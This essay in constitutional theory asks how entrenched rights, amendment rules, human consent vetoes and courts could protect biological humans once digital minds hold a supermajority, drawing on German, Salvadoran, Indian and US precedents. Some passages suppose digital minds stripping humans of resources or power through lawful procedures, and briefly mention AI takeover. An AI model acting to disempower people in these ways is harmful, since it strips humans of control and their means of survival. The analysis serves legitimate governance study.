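# Constitutional protection of biological humans under a digital supermajority

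## Digital majorities and entrenched rights: the background

Constitutional protection of biological humans under a digital supermajority is a problem in constitutional theory. It concerns a society that does not yet exist, in which humans are a small minority and minds running on computers cast most of the votes and fill most of the posts in legislatures, courts, police forces and armies. Existing democracies protect minorities partly by writing rights into a constitution that is hard to change. The problem is whether the same method would protect humans, and who would enforce their rights.

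A *digital mind* is a mind that runs on computer hardware, whether or not it is conscious. Engineers might design one from scratch, as they do today's AI systems, or copy one from a brain. A digital mind that copies the structure and working of a particular person's brain is an *upload*. Some writers use "digital mind" more narrowly. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a survey of 67 experts, reserved the term for computer systems capable of subjective experience. The wider sense suits a constitutional question better, because a legislator's vote counts the same whether or not the legislator feels anything. A *biological human* is a human being whose mind runs on a living human brain. This definition is easy to apply to everyone alive now, but may become harder to apply in the future.

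As of December 2026, no AI system has a vote or holds public office in its own right, but AI agents do a growing share of skilled work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the AI company Anthropic in which the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

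### How constitutions put rights out of a majority's reach

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constitutionalism* defines a constitution, in the minimal sense, as a set of norms that create, structure and possibly limit government power. Even an absolute monarchy has a constitution in this sense. People usually want a constitution to limit that power, and a *bill of rights* lists limits in the form of individual entitlements such as free expression, equality and due process of law.

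The classic American account of what a bill of rights is for comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's 1943 decision in *Board of Education v. Barnette*. West Virginia required schoolchildren to salute the flag, and Jehovah's Witnesses refused on religious grounds. The Court barred the state from enforcing the rule. It reasoned that a bill of rights exists to place certain subjects "beyond the reach of majorities and officials", for courts to apply as law. Protection from both groups matters here because digital minds might be both the majority and the officials.

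A constitutional right gives little protection if the government can remove it at will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an imaginary queen, Regina, who holds every power of government except the power to legislate about religion. This limit would hardly restrict her if she could drop it whenever she liked, but it would if she first had to persuade two thirds of her subjects to vote for dropping it. Making a rule harder to change than ordinary law is called *entrenchment*, and the share of votes needed to change it, here two thirds, is the *amendment threshold*. Real constitutions also entrench rules by requiring referendums, special assemblies or the consent of regions.

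If two thirds of Regina's subjects come to want the restriction gone, the amending rule lets them remove it and protects nobody. An ordinary majority that wants to strip a minority of entrenched rights has to break the constitution or win over some of the minority's supporters. A *digital supermajority*, meaning a share of votes and offices large enough to meet the amendment threshold, can do it by following the amendment procedure.

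The worry goes deeper if, as one line of reasoning in the same encyclopedia entry holds, a constitution binds the government but cannot and should not bind the sovereign people. In that case, humans' constitutional protection depends largely on whether digital minds belong to "the people". If they do, humans who lose a right through a valid amendment have only a weak complaint in constitutional law, even though the amendment may be unjust.

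The last of the standard devices is *judicial review*, the power of courts to set aside laws or official acts that violate the constitution. American courts have had it since *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), and most countries have some version. New Zealand is an exception, because its courts may not strike down legislation for exceeding constitutional limits. Parliament polices itself instead, and parliaments on this model mostly do so responsibly. This is only partly reassuring, since much of the pressure on such a parliament comes from its voters.

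### Why digital minds could outnumber humans quickly

Human electorates change slowly because each new voter, whether native-born or immigrant, takes about eighteen years to raise. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, which set out much of the present problem, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that digital populations would not face this delay.

The main reason given for expecting a digital majority is that digital minds can be copied. Software can be copied quickly and exactly wherever there is hardware to run it, and manufacturers can keep building hardware as long as the value of its output covers the cost. Each copy also starts as an adult with the original's skills. A digital population could therefore grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population would in several centuries.

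Requiring a two-thirds vote to amend a constitution, rather than a bare majority, would protect humans from a growing digital population for only one doubling period longer. A population of one million digital minds would match the world's eight billion or so humans after about thirteen doublings. One more doubling would make it about two thirds of the combined population, and another would make it about four fifths.

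Nobody knows how long that period would be, but *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) offers a way to think about it. Its model treats an AI instance, defined as a fixed quantity of computing power, as the individual. An instance's *yield* is the number of new instances its resources can finance in a normal cycle. While the yield stays above one, the population can finance its own growth. A larger deployed AI model contains several instances, so the population figure measures computing power rather than the number of separate characters, and an electoral roll compiled on the same basis would list hardware.

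Cheap upkeep also favors a digital majority. Shulman and Bostrom expect the hardware for a digital mind to cost much less than keeping a human brain and body alive, and a digital mind needs no housing, transport or clean air. They give a hypothetical case in which the energy that sustains one human for a month sustains ten digital minds for a year, a ratio of 120 to 1. They also point out that unchecked copying might stop only when a digital worker's wage just covers the cost of running it. Humans might not be able to live on that wage.

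Computer clocks run millions of times faster than human neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than people do, given enough hardware. This speed would allow more political change in each calendar year, even without adding voters. At a thousandfold speedup, a settlement that digital citizens remembered as a century old would have lasted about five weeks by a human calendar. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) warn in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that if wars, revolutions and expropriations keep coming at their historical intervals, but on digital time, a person would have to live through an implausibly large number of them to reach old age.

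How seriously should anyone take the numbers? The participants in Caviola and Saad's survey estimated how long it would take, after the first digital mind, for all digital minds together to match the welfare capacity (the capacity to be benefited or harmed) of various numbers of humans. The median answers were:

- one year to match a thousand humans
- two years to match a million
- five years to match a billion
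- ten years to match a trillion.

These survey answers are weak evidence. Participants were told to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system built by 2040, and the survey probably overrepresented people who already thought the subject important. The mean answer for a billion was 89 years, even excluding people who answered "never". Welfare capacity also doesn't measure the number of voters, since a few enormous minds could have a lot of it but cast only a few votes.

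Existing hardware is a firmer starting point. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at AI research, a single leading developer's current computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, assuming running costs like today's. This would be a workforce rather than an electorate, but its size would be on the scale of a small country's electorate.

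Caviola and Saad's participants said that shortages of computing power and capital, weak demand, public opposition, and government bans or rationing could slow the growth of digital minds. Rationing is the obvious remedy, but it is awkward because, as the law professor Ryan Calo explained in The Boston Globe's *Robots need civil rights too* (2017), the U.S. Constitution rests on biological assumptions, under which each person gets a vote and may reproduce. Calo asked what happens when an AI can make ten million versions of itself every second. A society could limit the copying or limit the votes, for instance by making copies share one vote, but it could hardly leave both rights as they are.

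### What a digital majority could lawfully do

If it does leave them as they are, democratic principles would entitle an enormous digital supermajority to political control. Shulman and Bostrom specify that this includes control over transfer payments and the system of property rights. Control over property rights is important because humans who could no longer earn a living wage might hope to live on savings, land and shares. The law defines all of these claims, and a legislature can redefine them.

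Their example is a universal basic income, paid from taxes to people whom AI has put out of work. If digital minds have at least as strong a claim to it as humans, and their numbers keep growing, the money runs short. An equal payment to everyone falls below what a human needs to survive, towards the smaller amount a digital mind needs. The state could aim for equal benefit instead of equal payment, but then most of the money goes to whoever is cheapest to support, because the sum that supports a human for one more day supports a digital mind for a year. The harm comes from applying a familiar rule of fairness to a population it was never meant for, not from hostility to humans.

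Shulman and Bostrom see room for compromise between the two sides, because in a vastly richer world even a tiny share of all resources could leave humans very well off. They find it difficult to see how such a bargain would be kept. It would require institutions, or some other means, to keep a policy protecting humans and animals in force indefinitely, even when its beneficiaries are "outnumbered and outpaced" by a large and diverse set of highly capable machines.

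Humans who are outnumbered by digital minds cannot rely on any protection that depends on winning votes. Being outpaced is a separate problem, because it defeats protections that depend on humans noticing a breach and reacting before it becomes irreversible.

A further difficulty is that the makeup of the majority can change. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, observe that a rule of "one AI instance, one vote" would give most power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest. The digital beings who promised to respect human rights might therefore no longer be the majority when the promise had to be kept. Someone might also create a majority deliberately, and that person could easily be a wealthy human. Bostrom and Shulman warn that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote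 democracy or regulate the production of such minds.

### Voters, officials and force

A "digital majority" can mean a majority of voters, of officials (legislators, judges and civil servants) or of armed force, and a society could have one without the others.

In a hypothetical republic, only biological humans can vote. They elect digital candidates because those candidates read every clause of the budget and answer letters the same night. The new legislators appoint digital judges and clerks for much the same reason. The army replaces its infantry with machines under digital command, and hardly anyone objects, since no family wants to send a child to the front. Humans still cast every vote, but when the legislature cuts the human pension fund and postpones the next election, they can appeal only to digital judges. If the judges agree with them, only digital police can enforce the ruling.

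Officials matter this much because laws need interpreting. Bishop Hoadly told the English king in a 1717 sermon that whoever has the final authority to interpret the laws is the true lawgiver. *Barnette* supports his claim, since it overruled a decision from three years earlier in which the same court, reading the same First Amendment, had upheld a compulsory flag salute. Justices Black and Douglas, who had joined the earlier decision, wrote in 1943 that they had changed their minds.

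As for force, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that even dictators now rely on a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, and that those supporters can withdraw their support. Automated armies and bureaucracies would remove that dependence. They have in mind a human ruler with obedient machines. If the soldiers were digital minds with political views of their own, the check would remain, but only digital soldiers could refuse an unlawful order. Bostrom and Shulman would have society build autonomous security and military forces only under the joint control of several stakeholders. Humans would presumably need to secure their place in that arrangement before they lost the other two majorities.

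In the reverse case, digital minds might hold most of the votes while humans still held the army. A digital electorate could then repeal the rights of humans but find nobody willing to enforce the repeal. Humans would be safe for a while, but because of the army rather than the constitution. The hard case for constitutional theory is when digital minds hold all three.

### What the question takes for granted

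Asking whether a constitution could protect humans in that case means assuming, without predicting, that digital minds have the right to vote and hold office. The experts whom Caviola and Saad surveyed expected public support for full civil rights for digital minds to remain limited in the first decade after they appear, and some U.S. states already deny AI legal personhood by statute. Humans could also lose control to machines that have no legal standing, but that would not happen through a constitutional amendment.

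The question also presupposes that digital minds are not uniformly hostile. If all of them wanted humans gone, and they held every office and weapon, no constitutional clause would stop them. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat that danger, an AI takeover, as a separate challenge. If all digital minds were devoted to human welfare, guarantees would be unnecessary. The cases of interest lie between these extremes, and their range is probably wide. Shulman and Bostrom expect some digital minds to differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's. Most might have no particular interest in humans, while some would gain from taking what humans own.

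Finally, the constitution must still work in practice, with courts sitting, officials counting votes honestly, and losing parties usually complying. This may be the most fragile assumption. Chan and colleagues argue that existing checks on power work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. The digital minds considered here could do that to any human. The remaining checks would have to be those that digital minds imposed on each other, so a human right would protect people only if some of those minds were able and willing to stop the rest.

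## Amendment rules and when a minority can block a change

The simplest way for some voters to stop the rest from changing a constitution is to vote no in large enough numbers. Suppose the amendment threshold is *q*, and a minority holding a share *h* of the votes opposes an amendment as a bloc. Even if everyone else votes yes, the yes vote reaches only 1 − *h*. The bloc can therefore stop the amendment only if

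*h* > 1 − *q*

To block an amendment, a minority needs more than one third of the votes under a two-thirds threshold and more than one tenth under a nine-tenths threshold. Enough of its members also have to vote against the amendment. Humans with 40% of the vote and no digital allies could stop a two-thirds amendment only if more than five in six of them opposed it.

Amending the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, takes two thirds of both houses of parliament. In the February 2025 election, the far-right AfD and The Left together won enough seats to block amendments in the next lower house, the Bundestag. According to OSW's *Agency on credit* (2025), an analysis from a Warsaw research center, the parties that wanted looser debt limits therefore passed their amendment in the outgoing Bundestag. They got 512 of 733 votes and needed 489. Clean Energy Wire reported that the new Bundestag was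 due to meet a week later. The Constitutional Court had declined to stop the vote, according to the law firm Noerr.

A blocking minority does not need a common program. The AfD objected to debt-financed investment, while The Left objected to borrowing for defense. Humans might likewise find digital allies who did not care about humans but opposed a particular amendment. A group that expects to lose its supermajority has a strong reason to amend the constitution first, but humans could do so only while they and their allies still held two thirds.

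### What a supermajority rule protects

A two-thirds rule favors whatever the constitution already provides, no matter who benefits. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* explains that, by May's theorem, only majority rule satisfies four conditions on group decisions, including anonymity (the rule treats all voters alike) and neutrality (it treats both outcomes alike). Supermajority rules satisfy anonymity but not neutrality, so a two-thirds rule makes the text harder to change without giving a human's vote any extra weight.

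A high threshold for amendments helps humans only where the constitution already favors them. The U.S. Constitution, for instance, contains no right to food, housing or an income. If humans came to need such a right, they would be the ones seeking an amendment. With a tenth of the votes, they would have to win over about 44% of digital voters under majority rule, 63% under a two-thirds rule and 89% under a nine-tenths rule.

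In *Counting the Many*, the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg warns vulnerable minorities against relying on supermajority rules, because such rules can obstruct new rights as easily as they prevent the repeal of old ones. The Equal Rights Amendment, which would have written equality of the sexes into the U.S. Constitution, passed Congress with well over two thirds of the vote but stalled at 35 of the 38 states it needed. A change of seven votes across three state senates would have been enough to ratify it. Southern senators also used the filibuster, which lets a minority hold up a bill, against civil rights legislation.

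One of Schwartzberg's examples shows why people still favor higher thresholds. In 2008, California voters took away same-sex couples' right to marry by a 52.3% vote, only months after the state's supreme court had recognized it. A two-thirds rule would have protected that right because the status quo happened to favor the couples.

*When Should the Majority Rule?* distinguishes the U.S. Bill of Rights, which protects the rights of individuals, from supermajority rules for legislation, which protect the interests, though arguably not the rights, of legislative minorities. Supermajority rules give any large enough bloc a veto it can use for any purpose. Digital minds that benefited from a gap in human protection could therefore block attempts to close it.

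### A digital electorate that doubles every month

Suppose that 8.3 billion humans can vote (a generous figure, since it includes children), and that digital voters start at one million and double every month. Digital minds hold a share *q* of all votes once they outnumber humans by *q*/(1 − *q*) to one, which is two to one for a two-thirds share and nine to one for nine tenths. The number of months this takes is

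*t* = log₂(8,300 × *q*/(1 − *q*))

| Amendment threshold | Digital voters needed | Months until digital minds reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 16.6 billion | 14.0 |
| Three quarters | 24.9 billion | 14.6 |
| Nine tenths | 74.7 billion | 16.2 |
| 99% | 822 billion | 19.6 |

Raising the amendment threshold from two thirds to 99% would make the constitution almost impossible to amend, but would extend humans' ability to block changes by less than six months. Raising it further to 99.9% would add a little over three months.

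The monthly doubling is only an assumption. With yearly doubling, the same change would add more than five years. The digital population might also stop growing. At 50 billion, it would hold about 86% of the votes, enough to meet a three-quarters threshold but not a nine-tenths one. A high threshold could therefore work well if something else, such as a shortage of chips, limited the digital population.

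A higher threshold would also reduce the number of digital allies that humans needed. With 1% of the votes, humans could block a two-thirds amendment only if about a third of digital voters joined them. With a nine-tenths threshold, they would need only about one in eleven. This is probably the best argument for a high threshold, though, as described above, a similarly small group could then block anything that humans wanted to add.

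### Limiting the creation of voters

If the problem is the creation of new voters, the obvious solution is to restrict it. Shulman and Bostrom defend such restrictions by imagining that people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. Human societies would very likely regulate this, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond covering each child's needs or by issuing a fixed quota of permits. If such a rule would be acceptable for humans with that ability, it may be acceptable for digital minds that actually have it. To preserve a human veto under a two-thirds rule, the quota would have to keep the number of digital voters below twice the number of human voters and tighten if the human population fell.

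Enforcement is the weak point because a copy can run on any suitable computer. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would have to be able to govern what happens on all such computers, including privately owned ones. They suggest a digital inspector that reports any crime and then deletes its other memories of the search. But if digital minds held most police jobs, they would also run the inspections.

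A quota also raises the question of how to treat illegally created minds. In *Ideas wanted*, a 2013 discussion on the forum LessWrong about democracy in a world of uploads, one commenter proposed transferring the creator's property and rights to the illegal copy as a deterrent. Another asked what happens to somebody who makes a hundred copies before the police arrive, since a hundredth of a person's property may be too little to live on. Bostrom and Shulman allow for measures that limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies. Such limits remove the electoral reward for making the copies, but leave a class of adults with less political power than their neighbors.

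Society might instead permit the copying but withhold the vote from all digital minds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues mainly for negative digital rights, such as holding property and making contracts, and warns that some rights would make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. Withholding votes would prevent a digital supermajority from arising, but it would not protect humans once one exists. A government that decides who may vote can also admit enough new voters to reach an amendment threshold, much as South Africa's government did in the 1950s by enlarging the Senate.

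### Splitting votes among copies

Vote-splitting lets people copy themselves without gaining votes. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who creates duplicates might have to share a single vote with them. A commenter in *Ideas wanted* proposed a more general version, in which everyone who has a vote today keeps it and anyone who makes a copy, "electronic or flesh", divides their vote with the copy, so the total never changes. If a million uploads and 8.3 billion humans started with one vote each, the uploads and their copies would together hold about 0.01% of the voting power, however many copies they made.

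The scheme would work well for uploads whose originals had votes, but it is unclear how it would apply to a mind that engineers design from scratch. If a new design gets a full vote, anyone who wants more votes will build slight variants instead of exact copies. If it gets a share of its maker's vote, a mind built by a company gets nothing, because companies don't vote. The human share of votes would also gradually disappear, because humans die and digital minds can restore themselves from backups. Letting heirs inherit votes would prevent this, but it would make voting power a kind of family property.

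Participants in *Ideas wanted* also considered making new copies wait for the right to vote until they had grown apart from the original, much as children wait eighteen years. This would at least stop people from copying themselves before an election and merging afterwards. The objection was that makers could design minds that never diverge, and would have good reason to.

Delay has one advantage over a higher threshold. If every new digital mind had to wait eighteen years to vote, the whole growth curve would shift by eighteen years, compared with under six months for a 99% threshold in the example above. The law would have to specify calendar years, because a mind running a thousand times faster than a human would live through eighteen years of its own time in less than a week. But eighteen calendar years would feel like 18,000 years to that mind, and it might not be willing to wait that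 long.

### Counting digital voters

All of these repairs assume that an electoral official can count digital minds. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) doubt this in *Artificial Persons*. They argue that "one person, one vote" presupposes discrete persons who each persist as a single individual, as humans almost always do. An AI system might produce equivalent copies of itself at will and then merge with them, or with other systems. There seems to be no clear answer to how many persons such a system contains, or how many votes it should have.

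*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes the same difficulty in practical terms. People can clone, fork and transmit AI systems, and identifying each individual by its hardware fails when one machine runs several models. Measuring total computation avoids having to distinguish individuals, but somebody still has to decide how to interpret the total.

The method of counting digital voters could decide whether humans can block an amendment. Suppose there are 100,000 AI systems, each running a million copies. If each system counts as one voter, humans make up more than 99.99% of the electorate and can block any amendment. If each copy counts, there are 100 billion digital voters, the human share falls below 8%, and humans cannot block an amendment even under a nine-tenths rule. Because the blocking share *h* depends on how a voter is defined, the power to write that definition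 needs at least as much protection as the threshold.

### A human consent rule

A human consent rule avoids this problem, because nobody has to count digital minds to apply it. Certain amendments would need both the usual supermajority of the whole electorate and a majority of humans voting separately. Humans could block an amendment with half of their own votes, whether they made up 40% of the population or a millionth of it. This is the only device considered so far that gives humans a veto that digital population growth doesn't erode. Humans could vote in a referendum or through a legislative chamber that only they elect.

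The rule requires a roll of humans, and whoever keeps the roll can add friendly names or strike off hostile ones. It also covers only formal amendments, so a legislature could cut the budget for human hospitals, or a court could read "health care" to include hardware maintenance, without needing anyone's consent.

Humans might also consent to something ruinous. Bostrom and Shulman warn that powerful AIs might find humans easy to persuade. Even without persuasion, a rich digital majority could offer 51% of humans generous payments to repeal all humans' rights, and it would have to pay fewer people as the human population shrank. Requiring two thirds of humans to agree would raise the price, but it would also let a smaller group of humans hold out for payment, which the digital majority would presumably resent.

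### Clauses that no amendment may remove

Some constitutions contain an unamendable clause, which no majority can change. Article 79(3) of the German Basic Law forbids amendments that affect the principles of Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy, or the division of the country into states. In India, judges created the limit. The Supreme Court held by seven votes to six in *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala* (1973) that Parliament cannot use its amending power to destroy the constitution's basic structure, although the text contains no such restriction. The U.S. Constitution instead has a consent rule, which lets each state veto any amendment that would take away its equal vote in the Senate.

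An analogous clause for humans might declare their rights to life and subsistence unamendable, but a court would have to void any amendment that violated it. Germany's version also depends on what judges take "human dignity" to include. India's doctrine depends on judges even more, since they created it and could presumably abandon it. They adopted it by a margin of one vote, and within days Indira Gandhi's government passed over three judges from the majority and made one of the dissenters chief justice. The doctrine survived, which speaks well for the Indian judiciary, but such a narrow majority is an uncomfortable basis for protecting a species.

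The American clause has a different weakness. It protects each state's equal vote in the Senate but not the Senate's powers. An amendment could leave every state with two senators while reducing the Senate to an advisory body. A digital supermajority could similarly keep a guaranteed human veto in place while moving decisions to a body where the veto doesn't apply.

Permanent clauses are also open to the objection that the dead should not bind the living. This objection is stronger when the living include billions of minds who had no part in drafting the clauses.

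### Protecting the amendment rule

A constitution can entrench a guarantee but leave the amendment rule that protects it easier to change. Suppose that repealing human rights requires human consent, but changing the amendment rule requires only two thirds of all voters. A digital supermajority could lawfully remove the consent requirement and then repeal the rights. The remedy is *double entrenchment*, which protects the amendment rule by the same procedure as the rights. A single clause can do this if it requires human consent for changes to the rights and to the clause itself.

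El Salvador's recent history shows both why this matters and where it stops helping. Its 1983 constitution banned consecutive presidential terms, and Article 248 made the provisions on alternation in the presidency unamendable. Any other amendment needed the approval of two successive legislatures. Olmedo (2025), in *From Term Limits to No Limits*, traces how these protections came apart:

- In May 2021 the Legislative Assembly removed every judge of the Constitutional Chamber and appointed replacements the same day. Four months later the new judges ruled that a sitting president could run again.
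- In April 2024 the outgoing legislature voted to let a single legislature amend the constitution. The next legislature ratified the change in January 2025.
- In July 2025 the Assembly used the new procedure to permit indefinite re-election, by 57 votes to 3 and in under four hours.

When the legislature ratified the shortcut, Amnesty International's *Ratification of the constitutional reform deepens the risk of human rights abuses* (2025) warned that it drastically reduced the space for public debate on fundamental decisions. Six months later, the Assembly ratified its amendments without debate, according to International IDEA's *Legislative Assembly approves indefinite presidential re-election* (2025).

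Double entrenchment might have preserved the requirement of two legislatures, which the Assembly removed by following the existing procedure. But it would not have protected the ban on changing the re-election rules, which was still in Article 248 when the Assembly violated it. Olmedo concludes that no domestic mechanism can correct that breach without an independent constitutional court.

### Replacing the whole constitution

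Even a perfectly drafted amendment rule does not govern the adoption of a new constitution. El Salvador's 1886 constitution contained an unamendable ban on consecutive re-election. In 1939, under the dictator Maximiliano Hernández Martínez, the country adopted a new constitution that kept the ban but exempted him. Under Article 146, the German Basic Law ceases to apply when a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect. Whether a digital supermajority could replace the Basic Law this way would depend largely on whether digital minds counted as part of that people.

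The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule discusses a "least-cost principle" formulated by the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, which holds that if a dominant majority will get its way no matter what, the law may as well let it do so with as little difficulty as possible. A digital supermajority that found the amendment rules too burdensome could be in this position, and the human veto would then affect only how the supermajority got its way.

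The United States adopted its current constitution through a maneuver of this kind. Its first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, required every state legislature to confirm any amendment, so Rhode Island alone could have vetoed one. The convention of 1787, to which Rhode Island sent no delegates, proposed a replacement that would take effect among the ratifying states once conventions in nine of the thirteen had approved it. When the new government began work in 1789, Rhode Island and North Carolina were not part of it. Rhode Island ratified in May 1790, less than two weeks after the U.S. Senate voted to cut off trade with it.

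Digital minds could do the same to humans without repealing any human rights. They could found a new state and take the power stations, tax revenue and army with them, leaving humans with a constitution that no longer governed anything.

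## What a guarantee for humans would have to cover

Humans left behind in that way would keep every right their constitution listed but might have no electricity. A *guarantee* is an entrenched promise of rights, resources or institutions to a group. To be of much use to humans, it would have to provide what they need as well as limit what others may do to them.

A guarantee for humans could include protections against harm (rights to life, liberty and bodily integrity), claims to resources (income, land, food, energy) and powers over collective decisions (vetoes, reserved offices). The majority would have to give up much more to honor some of these than others, and some would be much easier to violate unnoticed.

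### What the promises cost and how a breach would show

Protections against harm require the least from the majority, which mostly has to leave people alone and police those who don't. States already owe humans much of this. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) points out that a binding treaty protects everyone's life, liberty and security, and that international law forbids states to allow genocide under any circumstances. A state can sometimes be responsible for failing to stop killings by others, likely including AI systems. Breaches are fairly easy to see, since a killing leaves a body and a prisoner's relatives ask questions. Slow harms are harder to detect. If hospitals lose their best staff to better-paid work and a few percent more patients die as a result, nobody can tell which deaths the staff losses caused.

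Guaranteeing humans a share of resources would require more from digital minds, at least at first. Shulman and Bostrom imagine giving humans 0.01% of all resources and digital minds the rest. A utilitarian who would prefer digital minds to have everything should find this 99.99% as good, and humans might find it at least 90% as good as having everything themselves. But such a small share is enough only in an astronomically rich economy. In their hypothetical energy example, one human uses as much energy as 120 digital minds, so 8.3 billion humans would use as much as about a trillion digital minds. When digital minds reached two thirds of the vote, at 16.6 billion, humans would still use 98% of the energy. The human share would fall to 0.01% only at about ten quadrillion digital minds, some nineteen doublings later. The ratio is only illustrative, but it suggests that keeping the guarantee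 would take the largest share of resources just after digital minds gained enough votes to repeal it.

How easily people could detect a breach depends on whether the guarantee is set in money, a share of the economy, or physical quantities. Inflation can reduce the value of a fixed sum of money without changing the sum. A fixed share of the economy avoids this problem, but humans would have to rely on digital statisticians to measure the economy. Anyone can check whether a promised quantity of food or electricity arrived, but a list of quantities doesn't grow with the economy, and it omits whatever its drafters took for granted, such as air.

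A veto has no effect on the majority until humans use it or threaten to. The majority gives up little if the veto covers only changes to human rights, but if it covers energy policy, a small number of humans could hold up a project that billions of digital minds wanted. Abolishing the veto would be a very visible breach, but the majority could also make it useless in less visible ways. For example, if humans had thirty days to object to any bill and digital legislators passed forty thousand bills a month, the deadline for nearly all of them would pass before humans could review them.

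The majority would probably be most tempted to cut resources, where a breach could save a lot and be hard to notice.

### Rights for everyone and rights for humans alone

A constitution could give rights to all persons or only to humans. Rights for all persons have more defenders, because digital minds who let humans lose those rights would put their own at risk. Courts also wouldn't have to decide who was human.

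The number of defenders of the right to life depends partly on the legal status of digital minds. Alexander and Simon distinguish natural persons, whose fundamental rights no state may revoke, from corporate persons such as companies, which a state creates and can dissolve. Digital minds with only corporate status could make contracts, but they would have no right to life and therefore no stake of their own in defending it. They would probably not accept that status once they held most of the votes.

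A general right can also protect digital minds better than it protects humans. Alexander and Simon argue that U.S. law could require an off-switch even for AI systems with a fundamental right to continued existence, because suspending a system is reversible if its state is saved. They compare suspension to quarantine and pre-trial detention. The argument seems reasonable for digital minds, but judges used to such cases might come to read the right to life as a right not to be deleted. They might then see nothing wrong with cutting off power to anyone who failed to pay for it. A digital mind could resume when somebody paid the bill, but a human left without food or heat for a winter could not.

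Some human needs have no digital counterpart. The law professor R. George Wright, in *The Constitutional Rights of Advanced Robots (and of Human Beings)* (2019), argues that consciousness alone doesn't entitle anyone to constitutional rights, and that the holder must also have interests, including some it has adopted as its own. If he is right, a right of "all persons" to breathable air might have only human holders in practice, because a digital mind has no obvious interest in air.

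Rights for humans alone can explicitly cover food, air and hospitals. But only humans would lose if the majority repealed these rights, and digital minds may consider them unjust privileges. They could also conflict with a general right to equal treatment. A court might strike down a food allowance for humans as discrimination against everyone else, unless the constitution exempted it.

One compromise is to promise every person, biological or digital, enough to stay alive. This is a general right, but it gives more to humans because they cost more to support. But a growing digital population would exhaust the resources for it, as it would for a universal basic income.

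Rights shared by everyone are therefore suited to protecting humans from harm, but claims to resources probably have to be reserved for humans. This would leave humans with the fewest allies on resources, where the majority would have the most to gain.

### Losing everything without losing a right

Suppose a human needs 120 units of energy a month for food, water and heating, and a digital mind needs one. The constitution guarantees each human a pension of 180 credits a month, and a digital worker earns 10. A public authority sells energy to everyone at the same price, which starts at one credit per unit. As the digital population grows, demand rises faster than supply and the price doubles every year.

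When energy costs two credits per unit, the digital worker spends a fifth of its wage on it. The human needs 240 credits and has a pension of 180. Two years later, when the price is eight credits, the digital worker can still pay, but the pension buys less than a fifth of what the human needs. A human who sold a house for 12,000 credits when the price reached two could cover the shortfall for just under three years.

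Throughout this time, humans can vote, publish complaints and take the authority to court. Nobody searches their homes without a warrant or takes their property without paying for it. The authority charges them what it charges everyone else.

A land tax could have the same effect. If companies that build data centers bid up the price of land, even a 1% tax on the market value of a pensioner's land could exceed the pensioner's income. The pensioner would have to sell, and although the land would sell for a high price, other homes in the same market would be expensive too.

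Changes to the atmosphere would be worse, because humans could not pay to avoid the effects for long. Digital minds don't breathe, and their machines might last longer with less oxygen in the air, since oxygen corrodes metal and feeds fires. A law that let every factory remove oxygen from the air would apply equally to all but harm only those who breathe. A general right to life would give humans a better case here than against the energy price, but they might struggle to prove who was responsible if each factory's contribution was harmless by itself. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, though no single human or automated agent is the cause.

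### How courts treat neutral rules with unequal effects

Courts already hear complaints about rules that apply to everyone but harm one group much more than others. They disagree on whether the complainant has to prove that somebody intended the harm.

In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an unequal effect does not make a law unconstitutional unless the law also has a discriminatory purpose. Applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C. had to score at least 40 out of 80 on a test of verbal skills, and black applicants failed about four times as often as white applicants. The Court upheld the test. An unequal effect can still be evidence of a discriminatory purpose. When officials keep black citizens off juries year after year, for instance, the pattern may be so hard to explain otherwise that it practically proves discrimination.

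Humans would probably lose the energy case under this rule, because the digital legislators wanted to ration a scarce resource and affected humans only as a side effect. Purpose might be easier to prove against digital legislators than human ones if courts could inspect records of their reasoning, but in this case the records would show indifference rather than hostility.

The Court also worried that a rule based on effects might invalidate "a whole range of tax, welfare, public service, regulatory, and licensing statutes". A footnote cites a scholar who lists utility rates among the vulnerable charges, so an energy price is close to what the Court wanted to leave alone. The Court did allow legislatures to adopt effects tests by statute, as Congress had done for employment, but a digital majority could repeal such a statute without amending the constitution.

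Equal treatment can include taking a service away from everyone. Jackson, Mississippi, closed five public swimming pools after a court ordered it to desegregate its facilities, and the Supreme Court allowed this in 1971, partly because the city was treating black and white residents identically. A city with a digital majority could use the same reasoning to close its hospitals.

The European Court of Human Rights' *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007) is much more promising for humans. Czech educational psychology centers gave every child they examined the same tests, and recommended special schools with a more basic curriculum for those who did badly. Placement also required the parents' consent. In the city of Ostrava, 50.3% of Roma pupils were in special schools, compared with 1.8% of other pupils. The Court ruled for the Roma applicants without requiring proof that anyone had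 meant to discriminate. Its method has several steps:

1. The applicants show, with reliable statistics if they have them, that a neutral rule affects their group disproportionately.
2. The court then presumes *indirect discrimination*, and the burden of proof shifts to the state.
3. The state must show that the difference has an objective and reasonable justification, meaning a legitimate aim and proportionate means. Where the difference is based on race or ethnic origin, the court interprets this requirement as strictly as possible.

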